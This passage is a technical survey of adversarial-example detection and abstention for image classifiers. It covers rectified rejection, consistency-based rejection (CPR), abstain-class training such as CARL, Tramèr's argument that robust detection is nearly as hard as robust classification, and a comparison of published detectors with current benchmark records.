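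The ideal score uses the true label, and anyone who knows the label can reject every wrong prediction and keep every right one by comparing the two. The gap between 57.2% and 88.8% therefore shows that confidence misses most of the mistakes on attacked images, but not how much of the gap a score without access to the label could close.

True confidence alone does not perfectly separate correct classifications from wrong ones. Suppose the network classifies one image correctly with probability 0.40, and gives another image 0.45 for a wrong class and 0.42 for the true one. The misclassified image then has the higher true confidence. Pang and colleagues showed in their separability lemma that this cannot happen among images with confidence above 1/2. For a correct answer, true confidence equals confidence, so it is also above 1/2, while a wrong answer with more than 1/2 of the probability leaves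 less than 1/2 for the true class. Applying a confidence threshold of 1/2 and then a true-confidence threshold of 1/2 would therefore let through no mistakes.

### A second head that predicts the true confidence

Since the true confidence is unavailable in use, Pang and colleagues trained the network to estimate it. They added a small second output, or head, that takes the same internal features as the classifier and produces a number A(x) between 0 and 1. The rejection score, the rectified confidence, is

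$$q(x)=\mathrm{conf}(x)\cdot A(x)$$

The best value of A(x) is t(x)/conf(x), the probability of the true class divided by the confidence. For a correct answer this ratio is 1, so the head should leave the confidence unchanged. If the network assigns probability 0.8 to a wrong class and 0.1 to the true class, the ratio is 0.125, and multiplying the confidence by it lowers the score from 0.8 to 0.1.

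The training is ordinary adversarial training with one more term in the loss:

$$-\,t(x)\log q(x)-\big(1-t(x)\big)\log\big(1-q(x)\big)$$

This term is smallest when q(x) = t(x). The training procedure treats t(x) as a fixed target, so the term cannot pull the classifier's true-class probability towards values that are easier for the head to predict. The procedure also stops the term from changing the confidence on images that the network already classifies correctly. The head adds little training time. On a ResNet-18, a standard mid-sized image network, a pass through the training data took 320 seconds with the head and 316 without it.

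### What the separability theorem assumes

A learned head makes errors, and the main theorem of Pang and colleagues allows for them. Let ξ be a number from 0 up to but not including 1, and suppose that A(x) is within ξ/2 of its best value. (A similar bound on the ratio of the two also suffices.) Then among inputs with

$$\mathrm{conf}(x)>\frac{1}{2-\xi}$$

every correctly classified one has q(x) above 1/2 and every misclassified one has q(x) below 1/2.

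For a right answer, the best A is 1, so A(x) is at least 1 − ξ/2. Multiplying this by a confidence above 1/(2 − ξ) gives q(x) above 1/2. For a wrong answer, q(x) is at most t(x) + conf(x)·ξ/2. The probabilities of the true and predicted classes sum to at most 1, so t(x) is at most 1 − conf(x). Substituting this limit shows that q(x) is at most 1 − conf(x)·(1 − ξ/2), which is below 1/2 because conf(x) is above 1/(2 − ξ).

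| ξ | Error allowed in A | Confidence required |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | above 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | above 0.53 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | above 0.67 |
| 0.9 | 0.45 | above 0.91 |

A head that always outputs 1/2 is never wrong by more than 1/2, which corresponds to ξ = 1. The theorem then requires a confidence above 1, which no input can reach. Pang and colleagues conclude that any head better than a random guess gets some benefit from the theorem.

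They also write that the property stops an attacker from fooling the class and the score together, which is a stronger claim than the theorem supports. The theorem requires the head to be accurate on the attacked image, which the attacker chooses. If a network gives 0.95 to a wrong class and 0.02 to the true one, the theorem applies only when A is below about 0.49. An attacker who follows the gradients of both A and the wrong class may push A to 0.9, which makes the score 0.855 and breaks that condition. For correctly classified images, the assumption at a given confidence is the same inequality as the conclusion. The theorem therefore guarantees a reliable rejection rule if the head is reliable under attack, but it doesn't show that the head will be.

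To estimate how hard the head is to learn, Pang and colleagues divide the range from 0 to 1 into intervals of width ξ/2, so that the head only has to find the right interval. With ξ = 0.1 there are 20 intervals, and the task resembles classification into 20 classes. A model with 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10 might have 70% on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, so they guess that 70–90% of test images would meet the condition. Those accuracies are for clean images. Pang and colleagues compare training a head that stays accurate throughout the perturbation budget to training a provably robust classifier, which is the difficulty that rejection was meant to avoid. Tramèr argues on general grounds that rejection cannot make the problem much easier.

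### What rectified rejection gained

In their main experiments, Pang and colleagues used the rectified confidence alone, without the confidence threshold that the theorem requires. They found it hard to control how many correct predictions the combined rule rejected, and only about half of the attacked images qualified for the guarantee. The main comparison used PGD with 100 steps and 10 restarts, aimed only at the classifier. As before, the figures are accuracies on accepted images, with at most 5% of correctly classified images rejected.

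| Training | Rejection score | Clean | L∞, 8/255 | L∞, 16/255 | L2, 128/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Confidence | 86.5% | 57.3% | 34.8% | 69.1% |
| Adversarial training | Rectified | 86.9% | 58.2% | 35.3% | 70.2% |
| TRADES | Confidence | 86.1% | 57.6% | 37.6% | 67.9% |
| TRADES | Rectified | 86.5% | 58.5% | 38.1% | 69.0% |
| CCAT | Confidence | 92.4% | 51.7% | 45.1% | 67.1% |
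| CCAT | Rectified | 94.1% | 53.9% | 48.0% | 68.0% |

The rectified score does better every time, but usually by about one point. Under the 10-step attack used for the ideal comparison, the rectified network reached 58.4%, which closes less than 4% of the gap between 57.2% and 88.8%.

The new score may contribute little even to that gain. When the network errs, the extra loss term can reduce q(x) by lowering the confidence itself, so the training also makes ordinary confidence a better rejection signal. One entry in the ablation study appears to combine rectified training with rejection by ordinary confidence, and it reaches 58.5%, as good as the result with the rectified score. If that reading is right, the second head is mainly useful during training.

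Still, confidence was hard to beat. Pang and colleagues also tested scores from earlier work on detection, which compare an image's internal features with those of the training images. One of these, kernel density, measures how densely the training images' features surround the image's own. On the adversarially trained network, it gave 53.1% under the 100-step attack, four points below confidence, even after retuning. They attribute this to the features of adversarially trained networks, which form much less regular clusters than those of ordinary networks.

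Pang and colleagues also attacked the rejector, using five objectives that combine fooling the classifier with raising the rectified confidence. With 500 steps and 10 restarts, they report that their method still outperformed the alternatives. They also searched for the smallest perturbation that fools the classifier and lifts the score above its median on the training set. This took an L∞ change of about 38.6/255 for rectified rejection and 37.5/255 for a detector based on the network's logits, compared with about 15/255 to fool either classifier alone. These changes are far larger than the perturbations usually allowed, but a threshold at the median would reject about half of the training images. A detector that rejects only 5% of correct predictions would be much easier to evade.

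Chen and colleagues later retrained rectified rejection and attacked it by maximising the product of A(x) and the probability of each wrong class in turn. On CIFAR-10, its robust accuracy with detection (one minus the robust error with detection) was 48.8%, against 50.0% for an adversarially trained network with a plain confidence threshold. Rectified rejection was also slightly behind on SVHN (44.8% against 46.1%) and MNIST (91.2% against 91.6%). With 1,000 test images, differences this small mean little, but they don't suggest that the rectified score is better.

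### Rejecting answers that change nearby

A detector could instead measure how far an input lies from the nearest boundary between classes, and reject any input that is too close. An attack usually moves an image only slightly past a boundary, whereas a robust classifier should keep most clean images well away from one.

Laidlaw and Feizi (2019), in *Playing it Safe*, worked out what such a rule costs. Start with a classifier that always answers, and reject any input within a distance γ of its decision boundary. Let F(r) be the share of clean images that the classifier either misclassifies or can be made to misclassify by a change smaller than r. Then

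$$\text{natural error}=F(\gamma),\qquad \text{adversarial error}\le F(\varepsilon-\gamma)$$

Natural error here is the share of clean images that the detector rejects or gets wrong, and adversarial error is the share for which some perturbation leads to an accepted wrong answer. To get a wrong answer accepted, the attacker has to move the image across the boundary and a further distance γ past it, which uses part of the perturbation budget. A larger γ leaves less of the budget for reaching the boundary, but it also makes the detector reject more clean images.

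Nobody can compute the exact distance to the boundary of a deep network, so Laidlaw and Feizi ran an attack on each incoming image and rejected the image if the attack changed its class. Chen and colleagues developed this into a full defence, consistent prediction-based rejection (CPR), and tested it more severely. CPR works as follows:

1. Compute the predicted class ŷ of the input x.
2. Start at x and take m steps of PGD, each in the direction that raises the loss for ŷ, without moving more than a small consistency radius from x.
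3. Compute the predicted class at the end point, T(x).
4. Return ŷ if the two classes agree, and reject x if they differ.

The search has no random start, so it always gives the same result for the same image. On CIFAR-10 the radius was 0.0055, or about 1.4 levels on the 8-bit colour scale, and the search took 10 steps of 0.001. Chen and colleagues chose the radius so that CPR rejected about 5% of correctly classified clean images. The method needs no special training and works with any base classifier, but each prediction requires ten extra forward and backward passes through the network, plus one more forward pass.

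### The bound behind CPR

Chen and colleagues proved a more general version of the trade-off. Write the consistency radius as δε, a fraction δ of the attacker's budget. Let R(α) be the detector's error when rejecting a perturbed image is free only if the perturbation is larger than αε. At α = 0 this is robust error with detection. For an exact distance test, the theorem, which they state for two classes, is

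$$R(\alpha)\le R_{\varepsilon'}(f^*),\qquad \varepsilon'=\max\{(\alpha+\delta)\varepsilon,\ (1-\delta)\varepsilon\}$$

where the right-hand side is the ordinary robust error of the base classifier f* at budget ε′.

The proof considers the two ways the detector can fail. Suppose it rejects an image that the attacker has moved by at most αε. That image lies within δε of the boundary, so the original lies within (α + δ)ε of the boundary. Now suppose the detector accepts a misclassified image within the full budget. Acceptance means that every point within δε of that image has the same wrong class. Moving δε back towards the original reaches a point that f* still misclassifies and that is at most (1 − δ)ε from the original. In both cases, an attacker with budget ε′ could have fooled f* directly, unless f* already misclassified the clean image.

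With α = 0 and δ = 1/2, a classifier robust at ε/2 gives a detector robust at ε. This is the converse of Tramèr's reduction from detectors to classifiers.

Chen and colleagues give an example in which the gain is large. Suppose f* classifies every clean image correctly, and every image lies at least 3ε/4 from the boundary. Set δ = 1/4. With a budget of ε = 8/255, every image is at least 6/255 from the boundary, and the detector rejects anything within 2/255 of it. A perturbation of less than 4/255 leaves the image more than 2/255 from the boundary, so the detector accepts it and classifies it correctly. A perturbation of the full 8/255 can cross the boundary by at most 2/255, where the detector rejects the image, so the attacker never gets a wrong answer accepted. Without rejection, the same attacker would fool f* on every image within 8/255 of the boundary.

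As the example also shows, CPR helps only with images that the base classifier protects out to (1 − δ)ε but not quite to ε. If there are few such images, CPR adds little, and an image 1/255 from the boundary gets no protection. The theorem also concerns exact distances, whereas a ten-step search can miss a nearby boundary, and an attacker can look for inputs where it does.

### How CPR performed

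To test for this, Chen and colleagues searched for perturbed images where both the image and the end point of the defender's search had a high probability of the same wrong class. They also ran AutoAttack and an attack that only maximises the probability of a wrong class, and counted an image as broken if any of the attacks succeeded. The base networks were trained at a budget of 8/255.

| Base network and rule | Share of all clean images rejected | Accuracy on accepted clean images | Robust accuracy with detection, 8/255 | Robust accuracy with detection, 16/255 |
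|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, no rejection | 0% | 84.8% | 47.6% | 10.8% |
| Adversarial training, confidence | 13.0% | 90.6% | 50.0% | 10.5% |
| Adversarial training, CPR | 9.6% | 89.1% | 56.7% | 17.1% |
| TRADES, no rejection | 0% | 82.1% | 48.7% | 15.2% |
| TRADES, confidence | 9.6% | 86.6% | 50.0% | 15.1% |
| TRADES, CPR | 9.6% | 86.3% | 57.1% | 21.9% |

The TRADES rows allow a direct comparison because both rules reject 9.6% of all clean images, including many that the network would have misclassified. At that rejection rate, the confidence threshold adds 1.3 points to robust accuracy, while CPR adds 8.4. The measure counts rejected clean images as errors, so the improvement does not come from leaving them out. The improvement is also well beyond what chance would produce with 1,000 test images. AutoAttack alone, which ignores the rejection rule, would have overstated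 robust accuracy at 61.5%.

On SVHN, CPR raised the robust accuracy of the TRADES network from 52.0% to 62.0%, while a confidence threshold raised it to 52.9%. At 16/255 on CIFAR-10, however, the best version protects barely a fifth of the images. Increasing the consistency radius makes CPR more robust but rejects more clean images, and adding search steps has quickly diminishing returns.

The MNIST results can be used to check the bound. The consistency radius was 0.1, so with exact distances the detector's error at a budget of 0.4 could be no higher than the base classifier's error at 0.3. The adversarially trained classifier had a robust accuracy of 84.7% at 0.3 and 0% at 0.4. With CPR it had 90.4% at 0.4, well within the bound. The TRADES classifier had 89.3% at 0.3 and 86.7% with CPR at 0.4, so the approximate test kept most of the guaranteed protection but fell 2.6 points short. The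 most likely reason is that the defender's search sometimes missed the boundary, although the attack on the base classifier may also have been a little too weak.

### Teaching the network to abstain

CPR applies the same radius to every image and must run an attack on each one. Laidlaw and Feizi hoped a network could learn where to abstain, which would require only one forward pass per image. Their method, Combined Abstention Robustness Learning (CARL), adds an abstain class to the outputs and trains the network to minimise natural error plus λ times adversarial error. A larger λ makes the network more likely to abstain.

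Neither error has a useful gradient, so training needs smooth substitutes. For clean images CARL uses ordinary cross-entropy. For attacked images the loss should be small if the network either names the true class or abstains. With $p_y$ and $p_a$ for the probabilities of those two outputs, Laidlaw and Feizi tried

$$\ell^{(1)}=-\log(p_y+p_a),\qquad \ell^{(2)}=(-\log p_y)(-\log p_a)$$

If the network assigns an attacked image a probability of 0.1 for the true class and 0.8 for abstaining, ordinary adversarial training gives a high loss of 2.30. Putting the sum of the two probabilities inside the logarithm reduces the loss to 0.11, and the product form reduces it to 0.51, so training with either form makes abstaining an acceptable answer.

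The attack used in training also has to change, because a successful perturbation must raise some wrong class above both the true class and the abstain class. This was difficult because steps of ordinary size sometimes jumped over a narrow gap between the "correct" and "abstain" regions. A network trained against one version of the attack also tended to be weak against another, so Laidlaw and Feizi switched between versions at random. They then tested each network with six attacks and counted an image as broken if any attack succeeded.

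| Rule on CIFAR-10, budget 8/255 | Clean, right | Clean, abstained | Clean, wrong | Adversarial error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary distance, γ = 0 | 77.1% | 0% | 22.9% | 50.9% |
| Boundary distance, γ = 4/255 | 62.9% | 30.1% | 7.0% | 29.2% |
| Boundary distance, γ = 8/255 | 49.7% | 47.7% | 2.6% | 11.7% |
| CARL, sum loss, λ = 1/2 | 82.1% | 3.7% | 14.2% | 55.2% |
| CARL, sum loss, λ = 1 | 68.1% | 30.0% | 1.8% | 35.8% |
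| CARL, product loss, λ = 1/2 | 64.4% | 34.3% | 1.3% | 28.2% |
| CARL, product loss, λ = 1 | 52.8% | 46.5% | 0.8% | 12.1% |

CARL slightly outperforms the distance rule at comparable settings. With the product loss and λ = 1/2, it correctly classifies 1.5 percentage points more of the clean images than the rule with γ = 4/255, and its adversarial error is one point lower. The comparison is somewhat unfair to CARL, since the distance rule was tested against only one kind of PGD attack. CARL's advantage is clearer in its error rate on clean images, which is 1.3% against 7.0% because it tends to abstain when it would have been wrong. Most of the networks also abstained on nearly all images of pure noise, although the one with λ = 1/2 and the sum loss abstained on none.

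However, every setting with a low adversarial error abstains on a large share of clean images. CARL abstains on nearly half of them to bring adversarial error down to 12%. When Pang and colleagues tested CARL at a stricter setting, which allowed it to reject at most 5% of correctly classified images, it reached 51.7% accuracy on accepted images under the 100-step attack. A plain confidence threshold on an adversarially trained network reached 57.3%.

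Some trade-off between performance on clean data and robustness seems unavoidable. In *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining*, Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2021) proved that this trade-off exists for two-class problems, however the region for abstaining is chosen. They found the same pattern in experiments on MNIST with all ten digits. A better rejection signal can still give more robustness for the same number of rejected clean inputs, as CPR did.

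### A loss that takes the easier way out

Sheikholeslami, Lotfi and Kolter (2021), in *Provably robust classification of adversarial examples with detection*, also added an abstain class, with a view to proving that no attack within the budget could succeed. Their training loss has three parts. One is the ordinary adversarial loss, which always asks for the true class, and another is the ordinary loss on clean images. The new part is

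$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ \min\big\{\ell(x+\delta,y),\ \ell(x+\delta,\bot)\big\}$$

where ℓ(x + δ, y) is the loss for naming the true class and ℓ(x + δ, ⊥) is the loss for abstaining. The minimum lets the network take whichever acceptable answer is easier for that image.

In Chen and colleagues' version, the loss for the true class leaves abstaining out of its softmax, and the loss for abstaining leaves out the true class. Suppose the network assigns a probability of 0.45 to the true class, 0.45 to abstaining and 0.10 to everything else. Ordinary cross-entropy would be 0.80 for either answer. With abstaining left out, the true class has 0.45 of the remaining 0.55, and its loss falls to 0.20. The loss therefore stays low when the network splits its probability between the two acceptable answers, as long as the wrong classes get little.

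Sheikholeslami and colleagues reported that adding an abstain class improved the technique's provable robustness, especially at large perturbation budgets, though natural error was above 50% on CIFAR-10. Chen and colleagues tried the loss without provable guarantees, using PGD to find the worst perturbations, which allows much higher accuracy on clean images. The network's robust accuracy with detection was 46.7% on CIFAR-10 and 33.8% on SVHN, below the 47.6% and 45.1% that ordinary adversarial training achieved with no reject option.

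The network seems to have rarely used its abstain class on attacked images. It rejected 2.1% of clean images on CIFAR-10 and none on SVHN or MNIST. When Chen and colleagues varied the penalty for rejecting perturbed images, the measured error on CIFAR-10 stayed at 53.3%, which suggests that there were almost no such rejections to penalise. The ordinary adversarial loss, which does not reward abstaining, may have dominated training. CARL's loss on attacked images has no such term, and its networks abstained readily.

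Baharlouei, Sheikholeslami and colleagues (2023) later extended this approach in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Joint Classification and Multiple Explicit Detection Classes*. They gave the network several abstain classes because they thought one might be too crude to catch every kind of adversarial example. This led to a related problem. Without a further constraint, the network assigned all the adversarial examples to a few of these classes and left the rest unused, so they added a loss term that spreads the examples more evenly. Compared with a single abstain class, this raised provable accuracy under attack by more than 5% on CIFAR-10 and 2% on MNIST.

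Several abstain classes are no more expressive than one abstain class in a network with an extra layer to merge them. They help because they avoid that extra layer, and the standard method of proof loses precision with every layer. In a small demonstration with 400 points, the method failed on 13 for a two-layer network with two abstain classes and on 21 for a three-layer network with one.

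## The case that detection is nearly as hard as classification

Tramèr argues that detecting an adversarial image is nearly as hard as classifying it correctly, though researchers who work on rejection often assume it is much easier. He compares two hypothetical defences for CIFAR-10. Defence A always answers, and classifies 90% of images correctly under every L∞ attack of up to 4/255. Defence B can reject inputs. For 90% of images, it classifies the clean version correctly and, under every L∞ attack of up to 8/255, either rejects the image or classifies it correctly.

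At the time, the best classifier trained without outside images reached about 79% at 4/255, so most researchers would have doubted defence A at once. Defence B might have met less suspicion because there was no well-known record to compare it with. Yet the two claims are equivalent if running time doesn't matter, because either defence can be used to build the other.

### From a detector to a classifier

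Suppose a detector has clean error α, with rejections counted as errors, and robust error with detection β at distance ε. Tramèr proved that there is then a classifier that never rejects, with clean error at most α and robust error at most β at distance ε/2. It works as follows on an input x̂, which may or may not be perturbed:

1. Run the detector on x̂. If it returns a class, return the same class.
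2. If it rejects x̂, search all the points within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts, and return the class it gives there.
3. If there is no such point, guess a class at random.

To see why this works, take an image x of class y on which the detector is robust. The detector accepts the clean image as y, and it either rejects or labels as y every point within ε of x. Now let an attacker move x to some x̂ at most ε/2 away. If the detector accepts x̂, the answer is y, because x̂ is within ε of x. If it rejects x̂, the search cannot come up empty, since x itself is within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector accepts it. The search may find some other accepted point x′ first, but

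$$d(x,x')\le d(x,\hat x)+d(\hat x,x')\le \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}=\varepsilon,$$

so the detector must label x′ as y too. The new classifier is therefore robust at ε/2 on every image where the detector is robust at ε. On clean images it copies the detector's accepted answers, and when the detector rejects, which already counts as an error, it may still find the right class. The only property of distance that the proof uses is the triangle inequality, which says that a detour is never shorter than the direct route.

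A one-dimensional example illustrates the construction. Let class A be the single point 0 and class B the single point 10. The detector accepts inputs from −1 to 1 as A and inputs from 9 to 11 as B, and rejects everything else. An attacker with a budget of 8 can move 0 up to 8 or 10 down to 2, but neither reaches the range accepted as the other class, so the detector is robust at ε = 8.

The classifier built from this detector searches within a distance of 4. If the attacker moves an input from 0 to 4, the detector rejects it and the classifier searches the points from 0 to 8. The only accepted points in that range lie between 0 and 1, so the classifier correctly outputs A.

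An attacker with a budget of 5 can move the input to 5. A search within 5 of that point covers everything from 0 to 10 and finds accepted points of both classes. No other classification rule would help, because an input at 5 could have come from either class and any label would be wrong for one of them. A detector can reject the input instead. The best detector here can therefore resist any move shorter than the gap between the classes, which is twice the distance the best classifier can resist.

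Error-correcting codes follow the same pattern. Suppose a sender transmits each bit five times, so that 0 becomes 00000 and 1 becomes 11111. The receiver can detect up to four flipped symbols, because it takes five to turn one code word into the other. But the receiver can correct only two flips by choosing the nearest code word, since three would leave 00000 closer to 11111. In general, a code that can detect n errors can correct n/2, rounded down. Tramèr's classifier decodes images in a similar way, with clean images as the code words and the perturbation as the noise.

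### From a classifier back to a detector

The conversion also works in reverse, from a classifier with robust error β at distance ε/2 to a detector. The detector applies CPR's rule with a radius of ε/2 and an exhaustive search in place of the gradient steps, so it rejects x̂ if the classifier labels any point within ε/2 of x̂ differently. Its clean error and its robust error with detection at distance ε are both at most β.

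The proof follows the same steps as Chen and colleagues' bound for CPR. If the detector accepted a wrong class at some x̂ within ε of an image x, the classifier would also have to assign that class to the point halfway between x and x̂. That is impossible if the classifier is robust at ε/2 on x.

(Tramèr states this theorem for any metric, but the proof needs a halfway point. There always is one under the L1, L2 and L∞ norms. If every two different points were exactly 1 apart there would be none, and the theorem would fail.)

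On the line, a classifier that labels inputs below 5 as A and all others as B is robust at distance 4. The detector built from it rejects inputs between 1 and 9, so it is almost the same as the previous detector.

Converting a detector to a classifier never lowers clean accuracy, but converting a classifier to a detector lowers it to the classifier's robust accuracy, because the detector gets a clean image right only if the classifier was robust on that image. According to *VanillaBench*, the most robust CIFAR-10 network in the RobustBench ranking classifies 93.6% of clean images correctly and 75.28% under attack at 8/255. By the theorem, converting this network would give a detector with 75.28% robust accuracy at 16/255. The detector would also get only 75.28% of clean images right, because it would reject about a fifth of those that the original network classified correctly.

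### What carries over

Both conversions leave the trained network as it is and change only the procedure for handling new inputs. They need no extra training data, so they preserve sample complexity, the number of training examples needed to reach a given error.

The reductions between detection and classification do not preserve running time. With ε/2 = 4/255, each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image can take up to nine levels on the 8-bit scale, so an exhaustive search would have to check up to 9^3,072 images, a number with more than 2,900 digits. Gradient methods are far faster, but they may fail to find an accepted point even when one exists.

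Still, the owner of a truly robust detector could try using gradients to search for an accepted point within ε/2 of the input, since any such point gives the right class. If the search nearly always succeeded, the detector and search together would make a practical robust classifier. RobustBench's usual rules would exclude it because it runs an optimisation loop on each input. Such loops often make gradient attacks harder without adding much robustness.

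A limit on robust classifiers carries over to detectors if it holds regardless of running time. If no classifier for a task can be robust at ε without losing a certain amount of clean accuracy, then no detector can be robust at 2ε without the same loss. (Tramèr's paper gives the detector's distance as ε/2, which appears to be a slip, because in the example on the line no classifier is robust at 5 but a detector is robust at 8.) Tramèr uses similar reasoning to show that robust detection, like robust classification, can require more data, and that a detector's robustness to one type of perturbation can conflict with its robustness to another.

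Computational limits on robust classification don't carry over to detection. Learning a robust classifier is infeasible for some artificial tasks under standard cryptographic assumptions. A robust detector for such a task would imply only a very slow robust classifier, which those results don't rule out.

The "nearly" in Tramèr's title allows for a substantial gain from detection, because halving the perturbation budget makes classification much easier. *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard et al., 2024) reports the accuracy of an adversarially trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at a range of L∞ budgets.

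| Budget | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| None | 84.59% |
| 4/255 | 68.88% |
| 8/255 | 49.12% |
| 16/255 | 11.97% |

A detector built from this network could in principle reach 68.88% at 8/255 and 49.12% at 16/255, although its clean accuracy would fall to the same figures. A detector that beats a classifier by 20 points at the same budget is therefore not suspicious for that reason alone. The relevant comparison is with the best classifier at half the detector's budget.

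### The argument for scepticism

Neither theorem rules out a very robust detector. Tramèr's case against many published claims needs further premises, and runs roughly as follows:

1. A paper reports that a detector is robust on a certain share of images at distance ε.
2. If this is true, the detector plus an exhaustive search is a classifier that is robust on at least the same share at ε/2, with no extra training data.
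3. The best known classifiers are much less robust than that at ε/2.
4. Nobody knows how to make classifiers more robust by giving them unlimited computation at inference, that is, when they are classifying a new input.
5. The reported result is therefore about as surprising as a large new record in robust classification, and deserves the same scrutiny.

Tramèr thinks such a result more likely means that the attacks used in testing were too weak, though he says it might be a real breakthrough. The papers claimed no breakthrough in classification, and many of the detectors were simple statistical tests on a network's internal features.

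Tramèr argues that a robust detector would give us an explicit way to build a robust classifier from a network already trained on ordinary amounts of data. The existence of a robust classifier would not in itself be surprising, since human vision seems to be one.

The fourth premise is the most open to dispute, and Tramèr's evidence for it is indirect. He cites a proof by Schmidt and colleagues that, for an artificial task with two classes drawn from bell-shaped distributions, greater robustness requires more data however much computation is available. He also notes that adversarial training can reach 100% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images. Robust accuracy on new images is far lower, which suggests that a lack of data limits robustness.

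Later results on training mostly support this emphasis on data. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) trained networks on ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million photographs. Moving to a larger network more than tripled the computation but raised accuracy under PGD only from 54.7% to 54.9%. With about 13 million images, the same change raised it by 2.2 points.

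In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues added images from a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to the CIFAR-10 training data. Accuracy under PGD rose from 56.9% with only real images to 73.8% when nine-tenths of the training images were synthetic. Producing synthetic images takes computation, so more computation can partly make up for a lack of real photographs. However, this computation happens during training, whereas the classifier in Tramèr's theorem uses its extra computation at inference.

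Some evidence suggests that more computation at inference improves certified accuracy, the share of images for which the defender can prove that no attack within a given radius succeeds. *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (2025) tests DensePure, which uses a diffusion model to remove noise from many noisy copies of an image before classifying them. Voting among five predictions instead of using one raised the time to certify an ImageNet image from 17 minutes to 52. Certified accuracy rose from 57.0% to 64.6% at an L2 radius of 0.5, but only from 13.2% to 14.0% at a radius of 2.5. The paper's own network, which was trained differently, reached 22.0% at 2.5 in six seconds, so training seems to matter more than computation at inference when the radius is large.

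Tramèr had expected computation to help here, because checking more points can always prove more about a fixed classifier. Better proofs needn't mean the classifier has become harder to fool, so the DensePure result is only weak evidence against the fourth premise, especially as the gain nearly disappears at the large radius.

The premise is also close to the question in dispute. The theorem implies that anyone who thinks robust detectors are easy to build must accept that a slow search can produce very robust classifiers. It links these two beliefs without establishing whether either is true. The argument is best read as setting the burden of proof, so that a paper claiming a very robust detector should provide the evidence expected for an equally robust classifier at half the perturbation budget.

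### Fourteen published detectors

Tramèr applied this test to 14 detectors from papers published between 2017 and 2021. He chose papers that either gave a robust error directly or gave enough detail to estimate one. Many gave the detector's two error rates at some threshold, and for those he used the bound

$$R_{\text{det}}\le \text{FPR}+\text{FNR}+R.$$

Here FPR is the share of clean images that the detector wrongly flags, FNR is the share of adversarial examples that it misses, and R is the classifier's ordinary error on clean images. The sum may count the same image more than once, so the papers' results could imply even greater robustness than the bound suggests. But many of the papers tested only a fixed set of attacks, and Tramèr treated their results as worst-case estimates. This is a fair way to judge a security claim, but it may read more into the results than was intended in some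 of the papers.

The results of Raghuram and colleagues (2021) illustrate the bound. On CIFAR-10, their classifier had a clean error of 5%. At an L2 budget of 4, their detector missed at most 19% of attacks while flagging at most 20% of clean images. Out of 100 images, at most 5 + 19 + 20 = 44 can count as errors, so the robust accuracy with detection is at least 56%. By the theorem, a classifier with at least 56% robust accuracy at an L2 budget of 2 should then exist. The best classifier Tramèr knew of had 10%. He concluded that although Raghuram and colleagues had tried to adapt their attack to the defence, it was probably still far from the strongest possible.

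Miller and colleagues (2019) reported results that imply 75% robust accuracy with detection on CIFAR-10 at an L2 budget of 2.9. The corresponding classifier would have 75% robust accuracy at a budget of 1.45, whereas the best known classifier had 30% at that budget.

Twelve of the 14 papers implied a classifier better than any Tramèr compared them with. The table has 16 results because two papers each reported results on two datasets. The last column compares each claim with more recent classifiers.

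| Dataset and norm | Detector's budget | Implied classifier accuracy at half the budget | Best classifier in the survey | Still above the best known? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, L∞ | 0.5 | 98% | 94% | Unclear |
| MNIST, L2 | 4.2 | 99% | 72% | Unclear |
| MNIST, L2 | 8.9 | 74% | 0% | Yes |
| CIFAR-10, L2 | 1.7 | 90% | 66% | Yes |
| CIFAR-10, L2 | 2.7 | 43% | 36% | Unclear |
| CIFAR-10, L2 | 2.9 | 75% | 30% | Very probably |
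| CIFAR-10, L2 | 4.0 | 56% | 10% | Very probably |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ | 4/255 | 96% | 85% | Very probably |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ | 8/255 | 66% | 79% | Never was |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ | 20/255 | 81% | 59% | Yes |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ | 26/255 | 80% | 44% | Yes |
| ImageNet, L2 | 1.0 | 67% | 54% | No |
| ImageNet, L∞ | 2/255 | 68% | 55% | No |
| ImageNet, L∞ | 2/255 | 30% | 55% | Never was |
| ImageNet, L∞ | 10/255 | 76% | 30% | Yes |
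| ImageNet, L∞ | 26/255 | 7% | 5% | Unclear |

Tramèr describes the implied robustness in all 12 cases as far beyond the state of the art. That is true of most of them, but three exceed it by only two, four and seven points. An outdated baseline could easily explain margins that small, and the ImageNet classifiers in the comparison dated from 2019.

The MNIST result at an L2 budget of 8.9, also from Raghuram and colleagues, is impossible for a simpler reason. The budget is much larger than the average distance from an MNIST image to the nearest image of a different class, so an attacker can often replace a picture of a 4 with a genuine picture of a 9. No matter how the detector was trained, it must then either accept the picture as a 9, which is an error on the original 4, or reject a clean 9.

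### How the comparison looks now

The best robust accuracy on RobustBench has risen since Tramèr's survey. In July 2026, *VanillaBench* gave these records under AutoAttack:

| Dataset, norm and budget | Best robust accuracy | Clean accuracy of the same network |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞, 8/255 | 75.28% | 93.6% |
| CIFAR-10, L2, 0.5 | 87.28% | 95.5% |
| CIFAR-100, L∞, 8/255 | 44.78% | 75.1% |
| ImageNet, L∞, 4/255 | 62.12% | 78.8% |

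(A chart caption in *VanillaBench* gives a top figure of only 64% for CIFAR-10 in L∞, but the results in its text and those of Amini and colleagues support 75.28%.)

All four records belong to networks modified by MeanSparse, a step that Amini and colleagues add after adversarial training. In each channel of the network's internal features, it replaces values close to the average with the average. On CIFAR-10, this raised the L∞ record from 73.71% to 75.28%. Amini and colleagues acknowledge that the step hides gradients, which can make a defence look stronger than it is.

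They checked for this on a smaller network, where accuracy improved similarly under an attack that uses no gradients. Under a standard PGD attack, MeanSparse raised accuracy from 51.56% to 53.89%, and an attack adapted to the method lowered it only to 53.56%. Most of the gain therefore seems real, at least on the small network. Wu, Song and colleagues also reached 74.97% in 2025 without MeanSparse, so about 75% is a reasonable figure for the state of the art at 8/255.

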